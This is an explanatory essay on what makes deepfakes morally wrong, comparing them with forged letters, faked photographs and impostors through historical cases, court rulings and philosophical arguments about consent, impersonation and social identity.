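# What makes deepfakes wrong, and how their wrongs differ from those of earlier forgeries

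## What is a deepfake, and what is it being compared with?

A deepfake is a realistic image, sound recording or video that was made or altered with machine learning and does not record the event it appears to show. Most deepfakes show an identifiable person doing or saying something they never did or said. The word combines "deep learning", the branch of machine learning used, with "fake". Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, trace it to autumn 2017, when an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses mapped onto the performers' bodies. People have since used the same methods for many other purposes, from investment scams to satire. Philosophers disagree about whether deepfakes involve a new wrong or the same wrong as forged letters and doctored photographs, done with better tools.

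Suppose one forger writes a letter in a president's name ordering the army to lay down its weapons, and another makes a video in which the president appears to give the same order. Something close to this happened in Ukraine on 16 March 2022, about three weeks into the Russian invasion. Hackers broke into the television channel Ukraine 24 and made its news ticker show messages, apparently from President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, urging Ukrainians to stop fighting, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022). The ticker text summarised a deepfake video, also circulating at the time, in which Zelenskyy appeared to make the same appeal, according to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022).

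The ticker text was an old kind of forgery, words with a false name attached, and it is not obvious what the video added. Both fakes attributed to Zelenskyy an order he had not given, and their makers wanted Ukrainians to believe it and act on it. The video was not very persuasive. Fortune (2022) reported that Ukrainians ridiculed its poor picture and sound. The video may have counterfeited an act, where the text only misreported one. The philosopher Tom Roberts (2023) argues that a deepfake can make a speaker appear to perform a speech act, which is something done by speaking, such as accepting a proposal or giving an instruction. But presidents also give orders in writing, and a forged letter counterfeits those. Still, many people will feel that the video took something from Zelenskyy that the ticker did not, if only the use of his face. The philosophical dispute is largely about whether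 they are right.

### Conflicting definitions

Writers on deepfakes disagree about what the word covers, mainly over whether it requires intent to deceive. Texas's *S.B. No. 751*, a 2019 election law, made it an offence to publish a "deep fake video" within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. It defines such a video as one "created with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person performing an action that did not occur. The definition does not mention machine learning, so it would seem to cover a film with a lookalike actor. A 2025 Texas bill proposed removing the words about intent.

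Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, takes nearly the opposite approach, defining deepfakes by their technology and not by intent. He counts a video as a deepfake if it was produced by both a recording technology and a deep learning system, whether or not it is convincing, false or meant to mislead. He accepts the odd consequence that a photograph is a deepfake if the camera used deep learning to focus. He also considers the writer Nina Schick's alternative, which is to call all such media "synthetic" and reserve "deepfake" for those intended to deceive. That excludes some of the most famous examples, such as the comic clips of Barack Obama and Tom Cruise, and Habgood-Coote points out that Schick herself goes on to call the Obama clip a deepfake.

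Surveys of usage do not settle whether a deepfake must be deceptive. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, used a language model to sort the explicit or implied definitions in 659 peer-reviewed papers. Deceptive uses featured in 94.7% of the papers and non-deceptive uses in 16.7%, with some papers featuring both. These figures probably reflect what researchers work on more than what they would rule out, since an author writing about fraud detection has little reason to bring up satire. Meneses (2024), in *Seeking to define deepfakes from U.S. state laws*, collected the entries of nine online dictionaries and Wikipedia. By his count only one entry mentioned a motive, though the Macquarie Dictionary's entry, which he also prints, mentions misinformation, vindictiveness and satire. Neither entry makes a motive a condition, because both qualify the purposes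 with "typically" or "often".

The EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as an image, sound recording or video that is made or altered with AI, resembles something real (such as a person, building or event), and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2026) explains that the maker need not intend to deceive anyone. It treats content as authentic if it really has the source it purports to have, and truthful if it gets the facts right. One of its examples is a video in which a synthetic likeness of a chief executive congratulates the staff on the year's results. Even if every figure in the speech were correct, the video would be inauthentic. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, because nobody would take it for real.

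The European test depends partly on what the audience expects, so the same clip can be a deepfake on a news site but not in a cinema. Meding and Sorge had already criticized the Act, in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024), for leaving a blurry line between legitimate photo processing and manipulation. The Commission now addresses this mostly through examples. Removing a passer-by from the background will usually not produce a deepfake, but heavily editing the background of a news photograph may.

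The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) also defines fakes by their appearance, though it covers a narrower class. It prohibits publishing certain "digital forgeries", meaning intimate images of an identifiable person, made by any technological means, that a reasonable viewer could not tell from authentic ones. When the person shown is an adult, the offence depends chiefly on the absence of consent and on harm, and the prosecutor need not show that anyone was fooled.

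These choices matter because a definition can prejudge the moral question. If intent to deceive is part of what a deepfake is, then a pornographic fake whose maker labels it as fake is not a deepfake, and every wrong involving deepfakes will seem to be a wrong of deceit. In *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Cavedon-Taylor warns against tying the word so closely to deception, since some of the morally troubling uses have little to do with it. In this report, "deepfake" therefore keeps the meaning given at the outset, which does not depend on the maker's purpose. It excludes Habgood-Coote's autofocus photograph, which does record its event, but includes the synthetic audio of the speech that John F. Kennedy was due to give on the day of his assassination. The text was Kennedy's own, but he never delivered it, so there was nothing to record.

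A forgery is any object, such as a letter, signature, photograph or recording, that someone makes to pass as having an origin it lacks. Unlike the definition of a deepfake, this one includes the maker's purpose, so the two categories overlap only partly. The Zelenskyy video was both a deepfake and a forgery, while an openly labelled deepfake parody of him would not be a forgery.

A cheap fake, or shallowfake, is a misleading recording made without machine learning, for example by cutting, slowing, relabelling or staging. In 2019 a video circulated in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seemed to slur her words as if drunk. Meneses classes it as a cheap fake because its maker used only ordinary editing. Cheap fakes can ruin people. Rini and Cohen recall that Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, governor of Jakarta, gave a speech in 2016 about his opponents' partisan use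 of religion. Someone cut a word out of the recording so that he seemed to criticise the Koran itself. After an outcry, he lost his office and went to prison for blasphemy.

Impersonation is the act of presenting words or deeds as coming from a particular real person who did not produce them. It does not require an object, since a telephone call in that person's name is enough. Conversely, a faked photograph of a riot may be a forgery without impersonating anybody.

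### Kinds of deepfake

Deepfakes differ in how much of a genuine recording they keep. Face swapping puts the face of the target (the real person whose face, voice or identity a fake uses) onto footage of somebody else. The body, setting and movements still come from the original footage, so the event did take place, but with a different participant. The first Reddit videos were face swaps. The Zelenskyy video probably was too, as its makers seem to have filmed an actor at a podium. Facial re-enactment keeps genuine footage of the target and their surroundings but changes the lips and expressions to follow another performance.

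Voice cloning extracts the characteristics of a voice from a sample of speech and produces new speech in that voice, either from typed text or by converting what another speaker says. It can supply the sound for a faked video or be used on its own. Cavedon-Taylor notes that fraudsters used an audio deepfake in 2019 to take roughly £200,000 from a British energy firm.

Full generation from a prompt uses no footage of any version of the event, so the target's face is not placed on another person's body. The user describes a scene in words, and may add a picture of the person who is to appear in it. The model then produces the images from patterns learned from a very large body of earlier material.

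Much of the philosophical literature on deepfakes was written between 2018 and 2021 and reflects an earlier state of the technology. Cavedon-Taylor's survey describes training an algorithm on thousands of recordings of the person to be shown. Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, focus on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, until the fakes pass as real. Rini and Cohen define a deepfake by the mapping of one person's face or voice onto another person's body, which does not fit a video generated from a prompt. But they predicted that makers would stop pasting faces onto existing clips once they could simulate whole bodies, and would instead create "poseable, pliable representations" of their targets.

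Makers can now do this without much skill. Bukingolts (2025), in *Mimetic AI Systems*, catalogues ordinary commercial services that turn a line of text, a still image or a voice sample into new speech or video. As early as 2020, a text-to-speech tool could clone a voice from fifteen seconds of audio. Models can also imitate people absent from their training data by using a sample supplied at the time of use. A person therefore no longer has to be famous, or much photographed, to be easy to fake. Visible flaws have also diminished, and Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, calls competently made deepfakes near-indistinguishable from genuine recordings. An argument from 2019 that relied on viewers noticing flaws, or on the labour of collecting footage, needs a different premise in 2026.

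### Harms and wrongs

A harm makes someone worse off, while a wrong violates what someone is owed, and either can occur without the other. Suppose a man keeps his neighbour's spare key and, while she is away, lets himself in, watches a football match on her television, tidies up and leaves. Nothing is missing and she never finds out. He has not made her worse off, but he has wronged her, because it was for her to decide who comes into her house. Philosophers call this bare wronging, a wrong that sets back none of the victim's interests except the interest in having the right itself. Harm without wrong is just as common. A better baker who opens across the street may put the old baker out of business without wronging him.

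Comparing deepfakes with earlier forgeries can give different results for harm and for wrong. A faked video that makes a politician lose an election may harm her far more than a forged letter would have, yet wrong her in the same way. A fake that its maker keeps on a private computer may leave her no worse off but still wrong her, if people have a right over the use of their own faces. Greater harm is therefore not enough to show that deepfakes wrong people in a new way.

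### Candidate differences and possible victims

Five features of deepfakes might mark their wrongs off from those of older fakes.

1. The use of the target's own face and voice. A forged letter borrows a name and perhaps a handwriting. A deepfake borrows the target's likeness, the features by which others recognise a person. Mimics and retouchers have done so too, so defenders of this candidate have to explain what is special about the way a deepfake does it.
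2. The evidential standing of recordings. People do not believe a photograph in the way they believe a statement. Cavedon-Taylor quotes the philosopher Richard Moran on the point: a photograph keeps its value as evidence even if the photographer refuses to vouch for it, whereas a statement is a reason to believe something because the speaker presents it as true. Crippen, in *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes*, accordingly makes much of the harm depend on people mistaking deepfakes for photographs. Doctored photographs exploited the same trust.
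3. The power to generate any new performance. Whoever edited the Jakarta speech needed a real speech to cut. The user of a generative model needs no such material and can have the target do whatever the user likes. A letter-writer can also invent any words at all, but only words.
4. Live interaction. A letter cannot answer a question about itself. A person speaking through a cloned voice or face during a call can, as impostors always could, and without having to look or sound like the person they are pretending to be.
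5. Low cost. This looks like a difference of amount only, but it may affect the standing of recordings. As Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) puts it, people trust video partly because faking it has been expensive and slow. The philosopher Don Fallis argues that once faking is cheap, videos will carry less information than they used to, and that would include the genuine ones.

A fake may wrong its target, its audience and the public. The target is the real person it imitates, who in the March 2022 fake was Zelenskyy. The audience is the people to whom someone presents the fake, in that case the Ukrainian soldiers and civilians its makers hoped to mislead. The public is everyone who relies on recordings to find out what happened, including people who never saw the fake but must now wonder whether a genuine address by the president is also fake. Not every fake involves all three.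 In what Bukingolts describes as "contained" impersonation, someone copies another person and is the only one to see the result, so the target is the only likely victim. A realistic video of an invented flood survivor asking for donations has an audience to cheat but no target.

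## What was wrong with forged letters, faked photographs and impostors?

Older fakes could wrong people in at least five ways:

1. by deceiving the audience;
2. by attributing an act to someone who did not perform it;
3. by damaging a reputation;
4. by using a person for the faker's own ends;
5. by abusing a practice that other people rely on, such as news photography.

Most fakes involve several of these wrongs at once, so the wrongs are easy to confuse. But forgers have attributed acts to people without hurting their reputations, and newspapers have used people's faces without fooling many readers.

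### The people deceived

Deceit is the most obvious of the five, and an impostor can deceive people without making any object. In 1548 Martin Guerre, a peasant from Artigat in south-western France, left his wife, Bertrande de Rols, and their small son. In 1556 a man named Arnaud du Tilh arrived, claimed to be Martin and moved in with her. They lived together for about three years, until a quarrel over property led Martin's uncle to take du Tilh to court. The village shoemaker testified that Martin's feet had been bigger. But du Tilh knew so much about Martin's earlier life that the appeal judges in Toulouse were inclined to believe him, until the real Martin returned. Du Tilh was hanged in 1560.

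Peasants had no portraits to check a face against, and du Tilh convinced people largely by what he could tell them. If Bertrande believed him, he gravely wronged her, since she shared a bed with a man she had never agreed to share it with. The historian Natalie Zemon Davis argues that Bertrande realised the truth and went along with it, but other historians dispute this. Even if Davis is right, du Tilh wronged the absent Martin. He took Martin's house and land, and for three years whatever he sold or promised in the village counted as Martin's doing.

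William Mumler, a Boston engraver, deceived people with photographs. In 1862 he found a ghostly figure on a picture he had taken, and he then went into business as a medium. According to the American Philosophical Society, he charged ten dollars a photograph when an average portrait cost pennies. His customers received portraits of themselves with the pale figure of a relative hovering behind them, an effect he could get by exposing the plate more than once. National Geographic's *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'* recounts that a former client recognised one of the spirits as his own wife, who was alive.

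Mumler moved to New York, where he faced a fraud charge at a seven-day preliminary hearing in 1869. Photographers explained how to produce the same effects in a darkroom. The showman P. T. Barnum testified that he had bought some of the pictures to exhibit as humbug. The judge still dropped the case, remarking that whatever he might believe about trickery, the prosecution had failed to prove it, according to the American Museum of Photography's *William Mumler*.

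*I believe in faking* (Tucher, 2017), a history of early arguments over photographic manipulation, describes customers of Mumler's who trusted their feelings over the expert witnesses. One of them, John J. Glover, insisted that the dim old lady behind him was his mother. He may well have been happier for believing it, but if the picture was a trick, Mumler still wronged him, because Glover had paid for a portrait with his dead mother and did not get one. Mumler had not lied to the living wife in Boston, but she could complain that he had presented her as somebody else's dead relative.

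### Words and deeds attributed to the wrong person

On 25 October 1924, four days before a British general election, the Daily Mail published a letter supposedly from Grigory Zinoviev, head of the Communist International in Moscow, urging British communists to stir up the working class and build support inside the armed forces. Historians now generally regard it as a forgery, though they have not settled who wrote it. The governing Labour Party lost the election but gained about a million votes on its previous result, and most historians doubt that the letter decided the outcome.

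Zinoviev denied writing the letter. It can hardly have damaged his reputation, since he openly wanted a revolution in Britain, but it attributed to him an instruction he had not given, at a time when he had good reason not to give one. The forger used Zinoviev's name but was probably trying to harm the Labour Party. The makers of the 2022 Zelenskyy video, by contrast, were attacking the side led by the man they imitated.

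Forgers could use photographs to attribute deeds to people, as well as words. In 1871, after the French army had crushed the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government, the portrait photographer Eugène Appert sold a series of pictures called *Les Crimes de la Commune*. Habgood-Coote describes how Appert photographed the streets where the events had taken place, then actors in suitable poses. He replaced the actors' heads with those of real communards, pasted the figures onto the street scenes, and finished the result with paint and retouching. The captions gave dates and listed the people shown. Some of the heads came from his stock of studio portraits and others from photographs he had taken in prison, according to Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023).

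The method is close to face swapping, but done by hand and in still pictures. One of the pictures shows the killing of a group of Dominican friars from Arcueil. Communards really did kill them, but Appert had no record of it, and his picture made it look as if a camera had caught each prisoner whose head he used at the scene. It is uncertain how many people took the pictures for genuine. According to the Cardiff post, they convinced much of the French public, while Habgood-Coote's paper claims only that a public unaware of such tricks would probably have taken them seriously. In the 1930s a historian still thought they were real photographs, though of staged scenes.

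### Kant on speaking in another person's name

If a forged statement does the supposed speaker no harm, it is harder to see how it wrongs them. One old answer comes from a dispute about pirated books. In *Of The Injustice of Counterfeiting Books*, first published in 1785, the philosopher Immanuel Kant asked what was wrong with reprinting a book without permission. "Counterfeiting" in this old translation means such reprinting, and the text of a pirated book could be accurate.

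Kant had a personal interest in the matter, since pirates were reprinting his own works. But he rejected the usual explanation, that the pirate steals the author's property. The author keeps his thoughts whatever anyone prints, and a man who buys a copy owns it and may burn it in front of the author if he likes. Kant instead took a book to be a speech that the author makes to the public, with the publisher carrying it. The publisher in effect tells readers that a writer is addressing them through him and that he answers for none of it himself. Publishing is therefore a way of doing someone else's business in that person's name. The argument then goes as follows:

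1. Anyone who does another person's business in that person's name, against their will, must give up the profits and make good the losses.
2. The pirate does the author's business in the author's name, against the author's will.
3. So the pirate must give up the profits and make good the losses.

Kant argued that a pirate who bought his copy of a book fairly still had no right to publish it. Owning a thing gives a person the right to stop others from interfering with it, but no right to make anyone else do something. Publishing a book means speaking in the author's name, which makes the author answer for the speech, so the publisher needs the author's agreement. *What Is a Book?*, a later study of Kant's essay, points out that he began by asking what publication is, rather than what an author is. That makes his argument easier to apply outside the book trade.

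In one respect, a forged speech fits the argument better than a pirated book does. A pirate makes an author answer for words the author did write, while the forger of the Zinoviev letter made Zinoviev seem answerable for someone else's words. If making people answer for their own words requires their authority, making them seem answerable for someone else's surely does too. Kant comes close to this case when he discusses people who rework a book until it is substantially new. He thinks they may publish the result under their own name, but that it would be wrong to publish it under the original author's.

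In other respects Kant's reasoning fits forgery poorly. In his main argument, the pirate injures the authorised publisher, who has the exclusive right to do the author's business and loses trade, but a forged speech has no authorised publisher. To say that the forger wrongs the supposed speaker, one has to rely on a claim Kant makes near the end, that an author has an inalienable right to be the speaker whenever others deliver his words. Kant does not use this claim to show what pirates owe.

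A critic could also deny that the first premise covers forgers. The pirate carries the author's speech to readers, but the forger only pretends to carry the target's. On this view, the forger has lied about the target but has not acted for the target. The best reply seems to be that pretending to have someone's authority is one way of usurping it. A swindler who signs contracts as a company's agent wrongs the company, even if no court would enforce the contracts against it.

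Kant's argument also leaves out most pictures. He thought the lawful owner of a drawing or engraving could copy it and sell the copies without asking the artist, because an artwork is a thing that exists on its own, while a speech is something a person does. The argument would therefore cover a faked video of a president giving an order, but not a silent faked photograph of him asleep. It would not cover an openly labelled parody either, because the parodist speaks in his own name. So it explains at least part of what is wrong with forging someone's speech, but almost nothing of what is wrong with using someone's face.

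### Reputation, use and control

American courts had to deal with disputes over the use of people's faces once photographs became cheap enough to print in advertisements. Paolo Pavesich, an artist in Atlanta, found his portrait in a newspaper advertisement for a life insurance company, next to a picture of a shabby, sickly man. Captions identified Pavesich as the man who had bought insurance and the other as the man who had not. The advertisement quoted Pavesich as saying that his policies protected his family and paid him a yearly dividend. He had no policy with the company, and its agent had obtained the negative from a photographer without asking him.

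In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905), the Supreme Court of Georgia held that Pavesich could sue on two separate grounds, one of which was libel. The statement that he had life insurance was harmless in itself. But his friends knew that he had none, and would conclude that he had lied in print, perhaps for money, and was a "self-confessed liar". The damage came from readers who knew that the statement was false and believed that he had made it.

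The other ground was the violation of a right of privacy, for which Pavesich did not have to prove any particular loss. The court reasoned that his form and features were his own, and that the company had no more authority to display them in its advertising than to force him to stand on exhibition for the same purpose. The court added that someone who knows an advertiser is using his features must be aware that he is, for the time being, "under the control of another". It compared him to a slave who has no prospect of being freed and must serve a "merciless master".

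The comparison is extravagant, particularly from a Georgia court forty years after slavery ended there, but it shows that people complained of being controlled through their image long before AI. The complaint does not require a fabricated performance, because the photograph of Pavesich was genuine and only the words beside it were false. However, the judges had in mind a person who knows that their image is being used, and their description does not easily extend to someone who never finds out.

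The insurers could argue that no court had recognised such a right. Three years earlier New York's highest court had rejected a young woman's claim over the use of her portrait in advertisements. The Georgia judges answered that a court can give no remedy if a case is new in principle, but has a duty to apply the old principle if the case is "only new in instance". They thought privacy was an old principle, recognisable in the law against eavesdropping, for example, and photography was a new instance. They endorsed the New York dissenter, Judge Gray, who had written that instantaneous photography made it possible to take people's portraits against their will. Philosophers who disagree about deepfakes often disagree about whether deepfakes are new in principle or only in instance.

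Later cases concerned voices. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted the original singers of popular 1970s songs to perform them in television commercials. When Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down, it hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backing singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Several people told Midler that the commercial sounded exactly like her. The agency had licensed the song, and it used neither Midler's name nor her picture. The trial court thought the defendants had behaved like "the average thief" but found no law against imitating a voice.

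The federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, disagreed. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), Judge Noonan wrote that a voice is as distinctive and personal as a face, and that "To impersonate her voice is to pirate her identity." The ruling covered only deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. It also rested partly on the commercial value of Midler's voice. The court asked why the agency had approached her if her voice was of no value to it, and set that value at what the market would have paid her to sing. Midler eventually won $400,000 from the agency, and the Supreme Court let the judgment stand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Upholds Midler Copycat Ruling* (1992).

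Tom Waits had more than a fee at stake when an advertiser imitated his voice, because he refused all commercials and had often said publicly that they damaged musicians' integrity. In 1988 Frito-Lay's advertising agency, Tracy-Locke, based a radio advertisement for corn chips on a Waits song that made fun of salesmen. The agency hired Stephen Carter, who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits's gravelly voice. The agency's executive producer worried about the legal risk and recorded a safer version with another singer, but Frito-Lay chose Carter's. More than 250 stations broadcast it. Waits heard it while he was at a radio station, and spent days telephoning friends to tell them that he was not the singer.

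The jury's award, which the Ninth Circuit's *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc* (1992) upheld on the voice claim, put separate prices on what the advertisers had done to him:

| What the jury compensated | Amount |
|---|---|
| Market value of his services | $100,000 |
| Injury to his peace, happiness and feelings | $200,000 |
| Injury to his goodwill, professional standing and future publicity value | $75,000 |

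The largest part of Waits's compensation was for his feelings, and the jury added $2 million to punish the companies. He would have lost something even if the agency had sent him a cheque for the full market rate, because the advertisement made him look like a hypocrite. But the trial judge had told jurors that the singer had to make people who knew Waits's voice believe they were hearing him, not just remind them of him. So the advertisers could be liable for using Waits only if they had also deceived somebody, a condition that did not apply to Pavesich's privacy claim.

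The Ninth Circuit also cited a 1973 case about an image much like a face swap. *Esquire* magazine had printed a photograph of the actor Cary Grant's head on a clothing model's body. Grant, like Waits, had publicly declined to make money from his fame. That court held that if a jury found for him, he could recover for hurt feelings as well as for the market value of his image.

A New York tabloid, the *Evening Graphic*, had used the technique much earlier and for a cruder purpose. In the 1920s and 1930s it illustrated scandals with "composographs", collages that combined staged backgrounds and actors with stock photographs of the people in the news. One from January 1927 depicted the marital troubles of a rich New Yorker, "Daddy" Browning, and his teenage wife, "Peaches". Many of the collages were sexualised pictures of women, and the paper was nicknamed "the Porno-Graphic". It was notoriously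 unreliable, so readers may often have realised its pictures were fake. According to the Cardiff post, the pictures still spread a degrading view of women. The people depicted also had reason to object, since the paper was selling copies by placing them in scenes they had never agreed to appear in.

### How faking became an offence in journalism

Someone can abuse a practice only if it has rules that people have come to depend on. When the Mumler hearing ended, photography had few such rules, though some people already behaved as though it did. On 4 May 1869 a columnist in the *New York World* observed that people had treasured photographs in the belief that they could not lie, and were now learning that photographs could be "made to lie with a most deceiving exactness". The columnist imagined the preacher Henry Ward Beecher pictured in a woman's embrace, and feared for private reputations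 and for the work of future historians. The *World* had opposed Mumler in court, so the column was hardly neutral. But it anticipates much of what journalists wrote about deepfakes around 2018, and Habgood-Coote uses it to argue that deepfakes are less unprecedented than people think.

The belief that photographs could not lie was never well founded. Fineman (2012), in *Faking It*, a history of manipulated photography before Photoshop, calls it one of photography's great fictions. Early plates could rarely capture both land and sky, so photographers printed in a sky from another negative, sometimes reusing the same sky in many pictures. Portrait studios removed wrinkles because sitters expected it. At Gettysburg in 1863, Alexander Gardner and Timothy O'Sullivan moved corpses and weapons to improve their compositions. In 1898, film-makers used toy boats to depict naval battles of the Spanish-American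 War.

Whether Gardner and O'Sullivan wronged their viewers by moving the bodies depends on what viewers were entitled to expect. Tucher argues that viewers had little reason to expect photographs of current events to be more literal than studio pictures, since they got their news in words and engravings. That is a fair defence of the rearranged scenes, but not of the captions. In one case, the captions identified the same bodies as Union soldiers from one angle and as Confederates from another, which was a lie by the standards of any period.

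Tucher shows that reporters were the first to develop a norm against faking, though they were rather proud of the practice at first. From about 1885, American journalists used "fake" to mean adding colourful details they had not observed. A trade journal called this "not exactly lying" and suggested that readers of a scandal about a professor would prefer a charming brunette of sixteen to the washed-out blonde of 23 he had really fallen for. An 1894 handbook recommended truth in essentials and imagination in everything else. By the late 1890s, however, some newspapers were using verified facts as a selling point, and reporters were starting to think of themselves as professionals. "Fake" became an insult, and even the sensational *World* put up newsroom signs that read "Accuracy, Accuracy, Accuracy!"

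Commercial and artistic photographers took up the word "faking" just as reporters were dropping it. They used it to mean skillfully improving a negative or print. In 1902 the photographer Morris Burke Parkinson told the Photographers' Association of America "I believe in faking", and reportedly delighted the audience. Edward Steichen argued the next year that every photograph is a fake from start to finish, because the photographer's choices shape it behind the camera and in the darkroom.

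News photographers, a new occupation, needed to separate themselves from these colleagues. They also had to compete with sketch artists, whom many editors preferred because artists could draw events that photographers had missed. The photographers turned this limitation into a selling point, since they had to have been at the scene, while an artist could draw a rhinoceros without leaving home. They promised not to interfere with what the camera recorded, and the trade press attacked those who did. It exposed a newspaper that had erased the onlookers from a picture of the king of England inspecting a machine gun, and another that had paid a young woman ten dollars to be hung briefly by the neck to pose as a suicide victim. Tucher notes that the critics picked out the most flagrant fakes and mostly ignored small changes to snow or sky.

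The norm served the photographers' own interests, but a promise made for selfish reasons still binds the person who makes it. Once readers relied on the norm, a newspaper that printed a fake exploited trust that other photographers had earned. It wronged its readers by deceiving them, and arguably wronged honest photographers too, by making their pictures a little easier to doubt. The *Graphic*'s composographs broke the norm, whereas Gardner rearranged his battlefield before the norm existed.

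News organisations still enforce the norm that a photograph should show what was in front of the camera. Reuters fired an editor who had published altered images by the freelance photographer Adnan Hajj, according to *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes*. In 2015 the World Press Photo competition disqualified a fifth of its finalists, most of them for too much processing. Critics raised moral objections even in 1982, when *National Geographic* altered a photograph of the pyramids at Giza to fit its cover. The magazine had not defamed or impersonated anyone, but they thought it had broken this norm.

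## What does a deepfake take from the person it shows?

In Pavesich's case, the Georgia judges compared using a man's face in an advertisement without his permission to taking control of him. Philosophers writing about deepfakes have tried to make that complaint more exact, but they disagree about what the faker takes. Adrienne de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, argues that the faker takes the target's say over realistic recordings of their own face and voice. Nicholas Diakopoulos and Deborah Johnson, writing about elections, think the faker credits the target with something the target did not produce. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins think the faker interferes with who the target is to other people. On all these views, a deepfake can wrong its target without damaging their reputation, but the views differ over which older fakes wronged people in the same way.

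### Suspect, but not inherently wrong

De Ruiter argues that neither deception nor the potential for harm makes deepfake technology wrong in itself. Deception requires that somebody be fooled, and many deepfakes fool nobody. One husband made a video in which his wife appeared on a famous late-night show, and she knew she had never been there. A malaria campaign showed David Beckham appearing to speak nine languages in voices that were plainly not his. People can also do great harm with a chainsaw or a curling iron, and that doesn't make those tools wrong.

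De Ruiter does see a difference between deepfake technology and chainsaws: chainsaws are mainly used for innocent purposes, whereas the main purpose of deepfake technology is to produce footage that is not genuine. But film studios also produce realistic pictures of things that never happened, and few people condemn cinema for it. For De Ruiter, the relevant difference is what the footage is made from. A film camera records an actor who really does something, and only the story is false. A deepfake is made from data about a real person's face or voice, and can make that person appear to do things they would refuse to do.

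Deepfake technology is most useful when someone cannot or will not appear in a recording. People who have lost their voices to motor neurone disease may be able to speak through a synthetic copy. The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* gave persecuted gay people artificial faces so that they could testify safely. In these cases the technology helps people do what they want. But if the person is unwilling, the maker can bypass their refusal with very little footage or sound. This is why de Ruiter calls the technology morally suspect, though not inherently wrong.

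Her verdict on a deepfake depends on whether the target would object, whether it deceives viewers, and what the maker intended. It can be acceptable if the target consents (or at least would not foreseeably disapprove), the maker announces that it is a deepfake, and there is no malice. Intent matters because a deepfake can meet the other conditions and still be wrong. She imagines an extremist politician whose campaign secretly commissions a recording of him making inflammatory remarks about a minority. He consents and everyone can tell it is fake, so he can disown the remarks and still gain votes from the tension they cause.

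The minority has grounds to complain about that recording, but the politician does not. De Ruiter explains what a deepfake does to its target by appealing to the target's objection, and she draws on two philosophers for support. She takes from Kant the principle that we should never treat people merely as means, because they can reflect on their lives and pursue their own aims. Someone who makes a sexual video of a woman who would never agree to it uses her as a means to his own ends.

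De Ruiter thinks this is correct but incomplete. Kant identifies a person with the mind, above all the will. On that view a faked video overrides somebody's will, as many other acts do, and it is hard to see why the use of the person's face should matter. So she turns to the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that a person is a body, rather than something that has one. She also draws on the debate about face transplants, in which a surgeon claimed that "the human face is you". Other people recognise and respond to a person largely through the face and voice, so anyone who fakes these to show the person doing things they reject interferes with how that person's identity takes shape among others.

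She concludes that people have a right to digital self-representation. It forbids others to manipulate digital data representing someone's face or voice in highly realistic footage that shows them in ways they would object to. The right does not entitle people to decide everything about how others depict them.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the body to footage of the body. Merleau-Ponty was writing about the body through which a person experiences the world, not about pictures of it, and de Ruiter grants that the manipulated data are not the target's face. The picture matters to the target mainly because other people recognise her in it, which would be true even if Merleau-Ponty were wrong about the self.

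De Ruiter's reliance on the depicted person's objection causes a different problem, because presidents would object to a good deal of satire. A president's objection to a realistic comic video seems to count for much less than a private woman's objection to a sexual one, but the right as de Ruiter states it does not distinguish between them. She only outlines the right, so a defender could add an exception for satire, but would have to justify it.

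### A false credit

Diakopoulos and Johnson, as de Ruiter reports, see a deepfake as plagiarism in reverse, which they call "persona plagiarism". A plagiarist puts his own name on somebody else's work, whereas the maker of a deepfake puts the target's name or face on work he produced himself. The idea is meant to explain why using a person's likeness without permission seems wrong even if it does no harm to their reputation, rather as if the maker had violated a right of ownership.

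A deepfake gives its target credit they do not want, whereas plagiarism deprives an author of credit, so the comparison between the two is slightly misleading about the victim. The target is more like a painter whose signature a dealer has added to a stranger's bad canvas. Kant made much the same complaint about people who publish a reworked book under the original author's name.

The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney use a different term, "digital impersonation". De Ruiter adopts their emphasis on the digital, since a deepfake maker manipulates data rather than anyone's body. But she thinks "impersonation" describes only some deepfakes. An impersonator wants people to take him for somebody else, like a fraudster who telephones a company in its chief executive's voice. The maker of a sexual deepfake instead wants to control what the woman in it appears to do, so she has to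 remain another person. De Ruiter calls this virtual coercion.

Part of this dispute is about what "impersonation" means. In the broad sense, which does not require anyone to pose as the target, it covers the sexual video too. "Plagiarism" does not capture the coercion any better. If the maker put his own name on the video and labeled it fake, there would be no false attribution, but he would still be deciding what the woman appears to do, and she would probably still object.

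### Tampering with a social identity

Story and Jenkins argue that putting deepfake pornography on the internet without the consent of the living person it shows is wrong in itself, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, even if other reasons might sometimes outweigh that one. They ground this in a right that others not tamper with one's social identity, which is roughly who one is to other people. The right protects an interest in managing one's own relationships. For example, a teacher is one person to her pupils and another to her husband, and a sexual deepfake of her that reaches the school changes how her pupils see her without her having any say.

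The right does not cover everything people say about each other. Tampering implies intent, so someone who honestly gets a fact wrong does not violate the right. The falsehood also has to matter socially. Story and Jenkins mention a popular clip that replaces Tobey Maguire's face with Jim Carrey's in a dull scene from *Spider-Man*. Carrey did not consent, but nobody will treat him differently because of the clip. Story and Jenkins are also less certain that a deepfake is inherently wrong if its maker never shares it.

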